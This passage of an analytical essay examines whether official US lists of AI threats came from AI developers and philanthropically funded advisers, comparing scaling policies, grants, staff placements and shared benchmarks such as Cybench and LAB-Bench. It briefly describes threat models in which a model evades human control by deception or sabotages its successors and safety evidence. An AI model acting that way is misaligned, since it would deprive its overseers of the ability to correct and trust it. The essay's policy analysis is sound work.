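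Anthropic followed on 19 September with the first scaling policy. It covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on a scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy identified two general sources of such risk: people might misuse a model, for example to create CBRN or cyber threats, or a model might act autonomously and spread in ways its designers had not intended. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) mentioned that terrorists or states might use a model to create bioweapons.

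Anthropic introduced a series of AI Safety Levels, on which its promise to pause depended. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at the second level, which covered models that might give information about bioweapons but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks designed to test autonomous replication. The biological tests were the most advanced, though still in development. The company expected to work with cyber specialists later, and acknowledged that experts disagreed about the likely routes to an attack.

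Anthropic, the first developer to set thresholds, took the idea of graded levels and some of its precautions from government. It modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which prescribe stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous organisms, and its measures for existing models overlapped substantially with the July commitments. It also credited advice from ARC Evals, the testing group within the Alignment Research Center, and mentioned policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

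Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards against these abilities.

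The order's wording resembles that of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung and colleagues from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other institutions had published on 6 July. The paper gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert to make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation, conducting offensive cyber operations, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order lists three of the four in the same sequence, and its third example ends with "through means of deception or obfuscation". This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Officials probably used the paper, or else both texts drew on the same earlier discussions. According to Politico, RAND, which had received philanthropic money, also helped to shape the order.

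However, officials did not copy the list exactly. They left disinformation out of the definition and added nuclear and radiological weapons. They may have judged disinformation less dangerous, or only wanted to avoid a quarrel about free speech, but the text does not show which.

The order also required developers to report to the government on models that used more than a set amount of computing in training, a criterion adopted for the time being. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, probably more than any existing model had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A company can calculate the amount of computing before it has a finished model to test, but that amount is only a rough proxy for danger, since a badly designed model might use a great deal of computing and still be of no help to a terrorist.

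OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December. It tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, and graded the risk in each category from low to critical. OpenAI could not release a model that remained above medium after safeguards, or further develop one that remained critical. A model would rate "high" for CBRN if, for instance, it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a threat. The October order had also named three of these four dangers, but its definition had left out persuasion.

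### Changes since 2023

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024), covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI development. It did not cover chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, but the company later extended the biological domain to include them.

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which directed the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The institute was to examine whether models could aid cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously and autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had made automated AI research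 one of its main thresholds.

The memorandum is the strongest support for premise 1, because every main category in the developers' policies, except persuasion in OpenAI's, now had a counterpart in an official American document. This near match did not last. The TRAINS taskforce, which began work the next month, added critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department left loss of control and automated AI research out of CAISI's mandate.

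The developers have changed their lists too. In September 2023 Anthropic named cyber misuse as a source of catastrophe, but *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had only two key thresholds, for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. The company no longer thought that autonomous replication, at the level it had first specified, required the third level of safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The version of the policy in force since July 2026 has one row for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones, but none for nuclear or radiological weapons.

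OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, for the first time since unveiling it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company replaced model autonomy with a narrower tracked category, AI self-improvement. It made nuclear and radiological threats a research category, for dangers that deserve study but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. It also removed persuasion, which it would instead handle through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

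The company published its criteria for choosing which categories of danger to track. A danger must be severe and measurable, with a plausible route to causing harm. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have done the same thing at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria favour sudden attacks over slow damage. Ordinary fraud may cost people a great deal in total, but it is not new and can be remedied, so it would be unlikely to qualify even if a model became very good at it.

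OpenAI also said it considers the views of outside experts, industry bodies and "the U.S. government and its partners". It would consult officials about safeguards if a model could help with nuclear weapons, because so much of the relevant information is classified. It said that Meta's framework had partly inspired its criteria and that its new reports parallel Anthropic's. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise refers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and to a British government guide. The developers' agreement therefore counts for less than three separate opinions would, and some of it may originate with governments.

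Google's current version, dated 17 April 2026, is its fourth since 2024 (Google DeepMind, *The Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI still based its approach on its 2025 version in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical cyber level. Later that month, it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

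### The lists side by side

The table compares the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum, the two American documents with the most detailed official lists, to the policies of Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google (April 2026). "State" refers to those two documents, not to current US policy.

| Threat | Side | Named by | Threshold | Attack or failure scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | State | Order and memorandum | Substantially lower barrier for non-experts; reporting at 10²³ operations for biology models | Non-experts design, make, obtain or use a weapon |
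| | Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Anthropic: significant help to people with a basic technical background. OpenAI: meaningful help to novices beyond the tools of 2021. Google: additional harm on a severe scale | Individuals or small groups make a known weapon; experts or a well-funded team develop a new one |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | State | Order and memorandum | In the order, the same definition as for chemical and biological weapons | Non-experts obtain or use a weapon |
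| | Developers | Google; OpenAI for research only | Google: the same as for chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI: someone develops or obtains a nuclear weapon undetected |
| Cyber misuse | State | Order and memorandum | Powerful operations through automatic discovery and exploitation of flaws | Attacks on a wide range of targets |
| | Developers | OpenAI, Google | OpenAI: automation of whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Google: additional harm on a severe scale | OpenAI: far more attacks of existing kinds; at the critical level, one attacker hacks military or industrial systems |
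| Automated AI research | State | Memorandum | None | A model develops other models with dangerous abilities |
| | Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Anthropic: AI could replace all its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress. OpenAI: help equal to a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher. Google: progress substantially faster than in the past | New abilities arrive faster than people can find and control the risks |
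| Loss of control | State | Order and memorandum | In the order, ability to evade human control by deception | A model deceives its overseers or does harm autonomously |
| | Developers | Anthropic, Google; OpenAI mainly for research | Anthropic: sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe is plausible. Google: a model significantly undermining human control cannot be ruled out | Anthropic: AI systems at a developer tamper with their successors or with evidence about safety |

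Google also has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which it defines as a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. Neither state document made that a test for frontier models. The order covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs at length, but the developers' scaling policies have no thresholds for them. Anthropic deals with some of these problems in other policies.

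Premise 1 is therefore close to true of names but much less true of thresholds. Even two developers that both worry about amateurs measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same danger might count as new under one policy but not under another.

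The developers were closer on how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's 2025 threshold of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, is almost the same as Anthropic's from 2023. For new weapons, Anthropic now sets a much higher threshold of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a far lower one of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developers' frameworks may have been a foundation for the law, as GovAI says, but legislators did not simply copy this threshold from them.

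### Who set the first thresholds

Many of these dates fit the hypothesis that the state named the threats first and developers were the first to turn them into thresholds for AI models.

The evidence is strongest for chemical and biological weapons. Governments had feared them for decades, and an official commission and a Swiss government laboratory had linked them to AI by 2021. Anthropic then wrote the first policy that would require stronger safeguards for a model able to help with such weapons. The order came six weeks later, with a looser definition and no tests. Officials had long used thresholds to grade microbes by danger, but they had not applied them to language models before September 2023.

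The cyber evidence is more mixed. DARPA had built its contest around finding and exploiting flaws automatically seven years before the order used the same ability to define a dangerous model. Anthropic's September threshold covered catastrophic misuse of any kind, without a specific level for cyber. OpenAI set one in December, so the state had described the dangerous cyber ability more precisely before a developer attached safeguards to it. In 2025 OpenAI's threshold for high cyber capability included the automated "discovery and exploitation" of vulnerabilities, a phrase very close to the order's. OpenAI may have taken it from the order, but both could have used standard computer-security language.

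Loss of control is a counterexample to the hypothesis. Philanthropists and researchers had worried for years about AI escaping human control, and a nonprofit tested GPT-4 for related abilities before any of the official documents of 2023 appeared. The White House included self-replication in July, and the order's definition of evading control closely matches the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Automated AI research was also a common concern among AI researchers before it appeared in the memorandum. Premise 2 is true for these two dangers, and there is textual evidence that the idea moved into government.

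The Commerce Department left these two dangers out of CAISI's mandate in 2025 and kept the biological, chemical and cyber threats, which officials had feared long before AI companies existed. This is awkward for the sceptic, because we would expect a government that was only repeating what others told it to keep the whole list or drop items more or less at random. But a new administration might have kept the threats that sounded like traditional security and dropped those it associated with its opponents, without looking at evidence about either.

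The sceptic has a better case on the attack scenario. Before 2023, much official thinking about bioterrorism focused on skilled people. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on a government scientist, and the Graham–Talent commission was more worried about biologists than about amateurs. The October 2023 order describes the dangerous user as a "non-expert". That July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack.

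Officials could have reached the same conclusion without him. The commission had discounted amateurs because the skills were hard to acquire, so anyone who accepted its reasoning would have had to reconsider amateurs once a machine might supply those skills. Experiments are needed to test whether a machine can do so, and in 2023 almost all the experiments on language models came from the companies and the researchers around them.

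## Philanthropic money and staff in government advice

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that the list of threats reached government through money, staff and tests. The part about money and staff is easier to check than most claims about influence, because payments and job moves leave records and the philanthropic funder publishes many of its grants. Those records are much less useful for judging whether a payment changed anyone's conclusions.

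### The grants

Most of the commonly cited figures come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given $55 million and then $42 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also reported that the think tank RAND had received $5.5 million and $10 million that year, and that nearly $3 million had gone to a first group of technology fellows in Washington. Open Philanthropy's own figures differ slightly from these.

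| Recipient and purpose | Politico's figure | Funder's figure | Funder's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, to open the centre | $55 million | $55 million over five years | January 2019 |
| CSET, general support | not mentioned | $8 million | January 2021 |
| CSET, general support | $42 million | $38.92 million over three years | August 2021 |
| First technology fellows | nearly $3 million | $2,869,940 | January 2022 |
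| RAND, policy training and a research fund | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, biosecurity | $10 million | $14 million | none given |
| RAND, emerging technology | not mentioned | $10.5 million | October 2023 |

The first two rows come from Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. For August 2021, Open Philanthropy lists $38.92 million and an article on CSET's website lists $42 million. Neither source explains the difference, but it barely affects the total, which is about $102 million by Open Philanthropy's figures.

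The differences over RAND are larger. Open Philanthropy confirms the gift of $5.5 million, which Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, also lists in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. But Open Philanthropy records $14 million for biosecurity, perhaps because it added to the gift after Politico's article. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. RAND may therefore have received up to $30 million, about twice the sum reporters found.

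Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records funding for the fellows. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, soon took over the programme. Politico asked Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, how much of its money still came from its first funder, but he did not answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, shows that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.84 million in 2023, almost 99% of the grant money listed there for that year.

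Two of the three recipients depended on a single donor, though CSET had some other support, including $2 million in 2019 from the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant for its work on AI and cybersecurity. RAND, the third, is a long-established institution that also does contract research for government departments.

### From the think tanks to the White House

Several of these grants are connected to the career of Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, before founding CSET in 2019. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it was backing him because it thought him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It also wanted someone whom defence and intelligence officials already respected. CSET would brief policymakers and prepare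 people for important government posts.

Matheny's founding team included former officials of the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, as well as a former Open Philanthropy analyst. Ideas could therefore pass from government to philanthropy as well as the other way. When someone with twenty years in intelligence joins a philanthropically funded think tank and later advises the White House on AI and security, the advice may come from their intelligence career rather than from the funder.

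Matheny was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned about AI and pathogens in 2021, before any AI company had a scaling policy. Because he led an institution that Open Philanthropy had paid to create, the warning is weaker evidence of independent government judgment than its date alone would suggest.

Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI project, to help write the administration's AI policies. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits while their employers keep paying them. The details come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), which drew on records the Examiner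 obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Open Philanthropy had provided most of the funding for the institution he came from. That is a real connection, but a weaker one than a donor paying an official's wages. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

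The policy the Examiner links most closely to Buchanan is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls, and the newspaper treats this as a sign of shared interests. But chip controls have little to do with the sceptic's premise, which is about how biological, chemical and cyber threats came to head the government's list. Buchanan was an expert on cyber conflict who had published a book on it in 2017, two years before CSET opened, so if he did put cyber misuse on anyone's agenda, he did not need Open Philanthropy to tell him about it.

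### RAND and the 2023 order

By April 2023 Matheny was chief executive of RAND, and Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend its gifts to RAND. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the White House, was a senior information scientist at RAND. On 19 April Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, with a detailed plan for Congress to license the development of advanced AI. According to Politico, he told them he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott made this request because the plan was not final.

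RAND received the first gift in the same month. If Alstott had already shown his plan to about forty people by the 19th, the gift is very unlikely to have led to it, though people at RAND may have known that money was coming. Hiday said the funding did not affect RAND's recommendations and that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and the danger of biological attack. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony from Alstott and other witnesses "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is about the strongest evidence in the public record of a funded adviser passing concern about a threat to a lawmaker, but Romney's words imply that he was already frightened.

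RAND then helped the White House write the executive order of 30 October. Matheny told colleagues about RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and Politico published an account in December. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised that account, including that the order contained extensive reporting requirements for developers. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated more of Politico's account in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. Cruz wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which ordered new safety standards and made developers report on their most capable models (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order contains all six policies that Alstott had recommended in his Senate testimony six weeks before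 Biden signed it.

Cruz's letter is a hostile source. It describes the order as a plan to control speech and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also says Matheny is still on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, although VentureBeat had reported that he left at the end of 2023. But RAND and its critics disagree less than they seem to about its part in drafting the order. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher interviewed by Politico and quoted by Liberty Nation complained that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of important provisions, when it should only have helped officials carry out their own priorities.

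Cruz thought RAND was playing down its role by speaking of initial recommendations. But making the first suggestion matters more to the independence of the government's judgment than writing the drafts. An adviser who suggests a policy in one sentence may have determined the decision, whereas a lawyer who writes many pages putting a minister's decision into legal language has not influenced it.

It is unclear whether RAND suggested any of the threats. RAND seems most responsible for the reporting duty, which concerns how to deal with dangerous models rather than which dangers to address. The three examples of danger that define a "dual-use foundation model" are in section 3 of the order, among the definitions. But section 4 has a part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so RAND's drafts may have covered these too. The order's definition closely matches the 2023 paper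 by Anderljung and colleagues, which is better evidence of where the wording came from, and officials could have read that published paper without RAND's involvement.

Alstott and Matheny of RAND both wanted licences, but the order required only reports. Officials may have thought licences unnecessary, or may have recognised that a president cannot create a licensing system without Congress. Among developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

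### The fellows

Open Philanthropy's money also reached government through the fellowships. Its call for applicants offered full-time placements of 6 or 12 months in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy lists fifteen fellows in the first group. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofit organisations, including one who went to CSET. Of the five in government, two worked in the Senate and three in the executive branch, at the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Pentagon's policy office and the health department.

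By October 2023, three senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to lead on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Politico also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The fellows' salaries came from the donor, unlike Buchanan's. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

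The senators' offices replied that fellows worked under supervision and did not make policy. Some of the fellows' jobs were also less relevant than a list of their employers would suggest. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office spent most of their time on a biotechnology commission, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Fellows in Congress could have had only an indirect effect on an executive order. Their placements show that the funder's network had access to lawmakers, but they are weak evidence that it influenced the order's list of threats.

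### Whether the money changed conclusions

The payments, the posts and at least some of the recommendations are documented. The claim that the money changed anyone's conclusions is an inference, and very few witnesses have claimed to see it happen.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, worked for a time at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has also received Open Philanthropy grants. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico article, she said that her superiors had repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks" to win future grants from the funder. A spokesperson for the centre answered that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant, in 2016, and that neither its work nor the grants had been directed at existential risks. The centre's earlier work does answer the charge, at least for its general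 interest in the subject. The denial about existential risks does not, since a catastrophe can kill millions of people without threatening humanity's existence. Other researchers told Politico that funding was distorting the debate, but would not give their names for fear of losing that funding. Their anonymity makes their claims harder to check, though it also suggests that the funder's critics have a reason to keep quiet.

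Some evidence suggests that donors do not control the advice. RAND researchers found no substantial increase in biological risk from the language models of the time, a result that did little to support their donor's case. Another RAND researcher, the military sociologist Marek Posard, told VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" in AI policy, and that nobody could push an ideological agenda at RAND because of the way it works. CSET said that it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its staff emphasise harms AI is already causing. RAND's unwelcome finding is better evidence of editorial freedom than these assurances.

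But Connell complained about which subjects her centre studied, and unwelcome findings do not rebut her complaint. The RAND team was free to conclude that the biological risk was small, though it was still studying biological risk. A funder can leave researchers free to reach their own conclusions and still strongly influence which questions they ask.

A common reply to the sceptic is that donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Examiner itself acknowledged. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for backing Matheny fit this description well, as does its grant to the private biodefence panel led by Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge. Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense — General Support (2016)* dates a payment of $1.3 million to August 2016, ten months after the panel published its national plan, so that payment cannot have influenced the plan.

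This means the recipients did not change their views for money, but the advice officials receive may still not represent expert opinion. Suppose that 100 specialists are qualified to advise on AI, and 30 of them rank AI-assisted bioweapons among the gravest dangers. If officials pick ten advisers at random, about three will hold that view. A donor then pays for ten more, all chosen from the 30. Now 13 of the 20 advisers, or 65%, hold a view that only 30% of the field shares, though none of them has changed their mind. Officials who assume the advisers are representative will greatly overestimate how common the view is. Those who know how the donor chose can allow for it, but they learn nothing from the ten extra advisers about how common the view is, and have to judge the advisers' arguments on their merits.

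It is uncertain how closely Horizon's programme resembled this example. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing them. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and that it valued ideological diversity. Even without screening, people who worry about catastrophes are probably more likely to apply to a programme that bears such a funder's name.

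The advisers were not clearly separate from the developers either. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants for Open Philanthropy and recommended its first gift to RAND, was one of the four members of Anthropic's board in October 2023. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic in 2021, promised to put any returns into his philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. These steps reduce the suspicion of greed but do not answer the sceptic's point about independence, because an official who heard the same warning from Anthropic, CSET and RAND might not have known that one person had a part in overseeing Anthropic and in funding CSET and RAND.

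Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the funder and Good Ventures provided a concentrated share of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that other donors "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". The essay appeared in October 2025, a month before the funder changed its name from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and added that many of its main grantees want no more than a minority of their money to come from any one source. It proposed bringing in more philanthropists. But its staff were already advising more than twenty individual donors on AI safety, and donors who all follow the same advice share the expense without adding independent judgment. The essay did welcome funds that advise donors separately, which would be more likely to notice something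 that Open Philanthropy had missed.

### The shortage of technical staff

Supporters and critics of the network agree that it grew partly because Washington had too few people who understood AI. Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. The 2023 order required more than a hundred actions from federal agencies. By the following April, they had hired only 150 people into AI roles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

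Other donors have also paid for staff in government. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google head Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows in Congress. Outside funding of government staff is therefore not evidence of an unusual plot by effective altruists.

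The shortage of specialist staff excuses officials for borrowing experts from think tanks, but it is a weak defence of the government's independence, because it also makes it less likely that anyone checked what those experts said. On Goldman's account, someone who agrees with a source adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the source been wrong. An office with no specialists can seldom tell when a source is wrong, so its agreement adds little evidence.

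### Removing the people

From 2024, ties to these organisations became a political liability. On 1 July that year, Cruz wrote to the National Science Foundation that critics had raised reasonable concerns about AI fellows shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people" (Senate Commerce Committee). Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he sent similar letters to the Commerce and Transportation Departments and the Federal Trade Commission, asking for details of anyone they had borrowed to carry out the order. The letter to RAND followed in September. Later that year he argued that GovAI, the British research institute whose staff had helped to write the Anderljung paper, had lobbied American officials and should perhaps have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

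Cruz's party was in the minority, so he could ask for documents but not compel anyone to produce them. The change of president in January 2025 had a more direct effect. Most of Biden's leading AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and some to the industry, according to Pirate Wires. In April 2026, a former Anthropic researcher took charge of CAISI and was asked to resign within days. If the researcher's past employer was the reason, experience that would once have helped a candidate had become disqualifying. If the reason was the researcher's own views, or a dispute over who should make the appointment, the episode would be weaker evidence about the network as a whole.

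Open Philanthropy gave another $6 million to RAND's centre for technology and security policy after July 2024. In May 2025, four months into Trump's second term, it added $2.5 million, part of it for training in technology policy (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). The network could still produce research and train staff, but it had become harder for those staff to hold senior posts.

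The biological, chemical and cyber threats stayed in CAISI's mandate after these people left, which suggests that the categories did not depend entirely on them. The mandate did lose loss of control and automated AI research, the two dangers that philanthropists and AI researchers had most clearly brought to the government's attention. Hostility to these people also did not keep their policies out for long. In May 2026, only weeks after the resignation at CAISI, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) described an administration returning to ideas it had mocked.

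The three threats' survival as government priorities fits the view that security agencies had their own reasons to worry about them, but it also fits institutional inertia. Once a list is in a mandate and agencies have assigned staff and built tests for it, it can continue even after everyone who originally believed in it has left. New officials can inherit a copied judgment as easily as a sound one. They are less likely to notice the difference if the specialists who could have explained it have gone. CAISI was small and had no permanent director, so it was poorly equipped to tell which it had inherited.

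## Shared tests and shared evidence

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument also includes the claim that the list of threats reached government through tests. A government that uses a test may also adopt its designers' view of the danger. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) tested two leading models on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that Open Philanthropy had helped fund. Open Philanthropy also supported several of the best-known studies of whether chatbots help people make biological weapons.

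### Cybench and LAB-Bench

Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, called capture-the-flag tasks, taken from four recent competitions for professionals. In each one, the player has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a secret string of text. The paper grades each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it took, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. An AI model types commands into an isolated computer, reads the output, and tries again until it submits the string or runs out of attempts. The scoring needs no human judgment, but the puzzles are smaller and tidier than most real networks.

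LAB-Bench tests skills that biologists use in research, whereas most earlier benchmarks asked about textbook facts, on which models already matched experts. Its public version has 1,967 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reading figures and tables in papers, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, created the benchmark and also measured how well PhD-level biologists did on it. None of the question categories is about weapons, but a high score suggests that a model would be useful in a laboratory, whether the work there is peaceful or harmful.

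Coefficient Giving says it supported both benchmarks, and counts their adoption by national AI safety institutes among its successes. According to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, the Stanford team behind Cybench received $2,937,000 in July 2024. The Cybench paper came out the next month, so some of the money probably paid for later work. Open Philanthropy made the grant through a call for proposals to test AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks". Through the same call, it gave $2,077,350 to New York University and $1,721,079 to the University of Maryland for cyber benchmarks. The three grants total $6.7 million, about two-thirds of CAISI's full-year allocation for 2026.

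Biden's 2023 executive order, which Zhang and colleagues cite at the start of their paper, had already urged more work on benchmarks for cyber risk. A philanthropist then paid a university to build such a benchmark, and a government institute used it.

### The joint tests

The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, both before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and findings. The cyber percentages below are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. They come from the institutes' technical reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

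| Test | Run by | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | US | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 45% (35%) |
| British cyber tasks for technical non-experts | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| British cyber tasks for apprentices | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| Five LAB-Bench categories | US | Below human experts on three, similar on one, slightly above on one | Below human experts on four, similar on one |

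The report on o1 gives two figures for the apprentice tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% later. The first is probably right, because there were 13 tasks and six out of 13 is 46%, while no whole number of tasks comes to 36%.

On Cybench, o1 did clearly better than Claude, solving every puzzle that any of the comparison models solved and three more. On the British institute's tasks it did no better than Claude, and its score on the easier ones was lower, though within the margin of error. Because the British institute had built its own test, the two governments learned that the result depended on the choice of tasks. If both institutes had relied on Cybench, they would have appeared to confirm each other's finding that o1 was better at hacking.

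There was no such comparison in biology. The British institute tested both models but did not publish its findings, so the only biological results the two governments made public came from LAB-Bench. In the Claude report, the two institutes said that the American biology tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, the US institute was "uncertain" how the model's biological abilities might translate into real-world risk, because it had no laboratory studies showing uplift.

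### Independent measurement with a borrowed test

The institutes' own Cybench tests showed that the benchmark designers' figures considerably underestimated the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The designers, Zhang and colleagues, gave the model one attempt at each puzzle, with at most 15 steps. It solved 17.5% of the puzzles, and none that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes. The US institute corrected faults in some puzzles, wrote its own software for running the models, and allowed ten attempts of up to 100 messages each. Under these conditions, the same model solved 32.5%. In all ten attempts it solved two puzzles that had taken human teams 20 and 32 minutes, according to US AISI and UK AISI.

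The US institute also found a weakness in LAB-Bench. Its creators had wondered whether models sometimes found the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones. The institute rewrote 200 of the questions so that models had to produce their own answers, and scores generally fell. Some of the new errors were tiny, such as giving a length as 380 instead of 379, but the change still showed that multiple-choice scores could exaggerate what a model understood. On Goldman's account, this kind of checking gives a follower's agreement some value.

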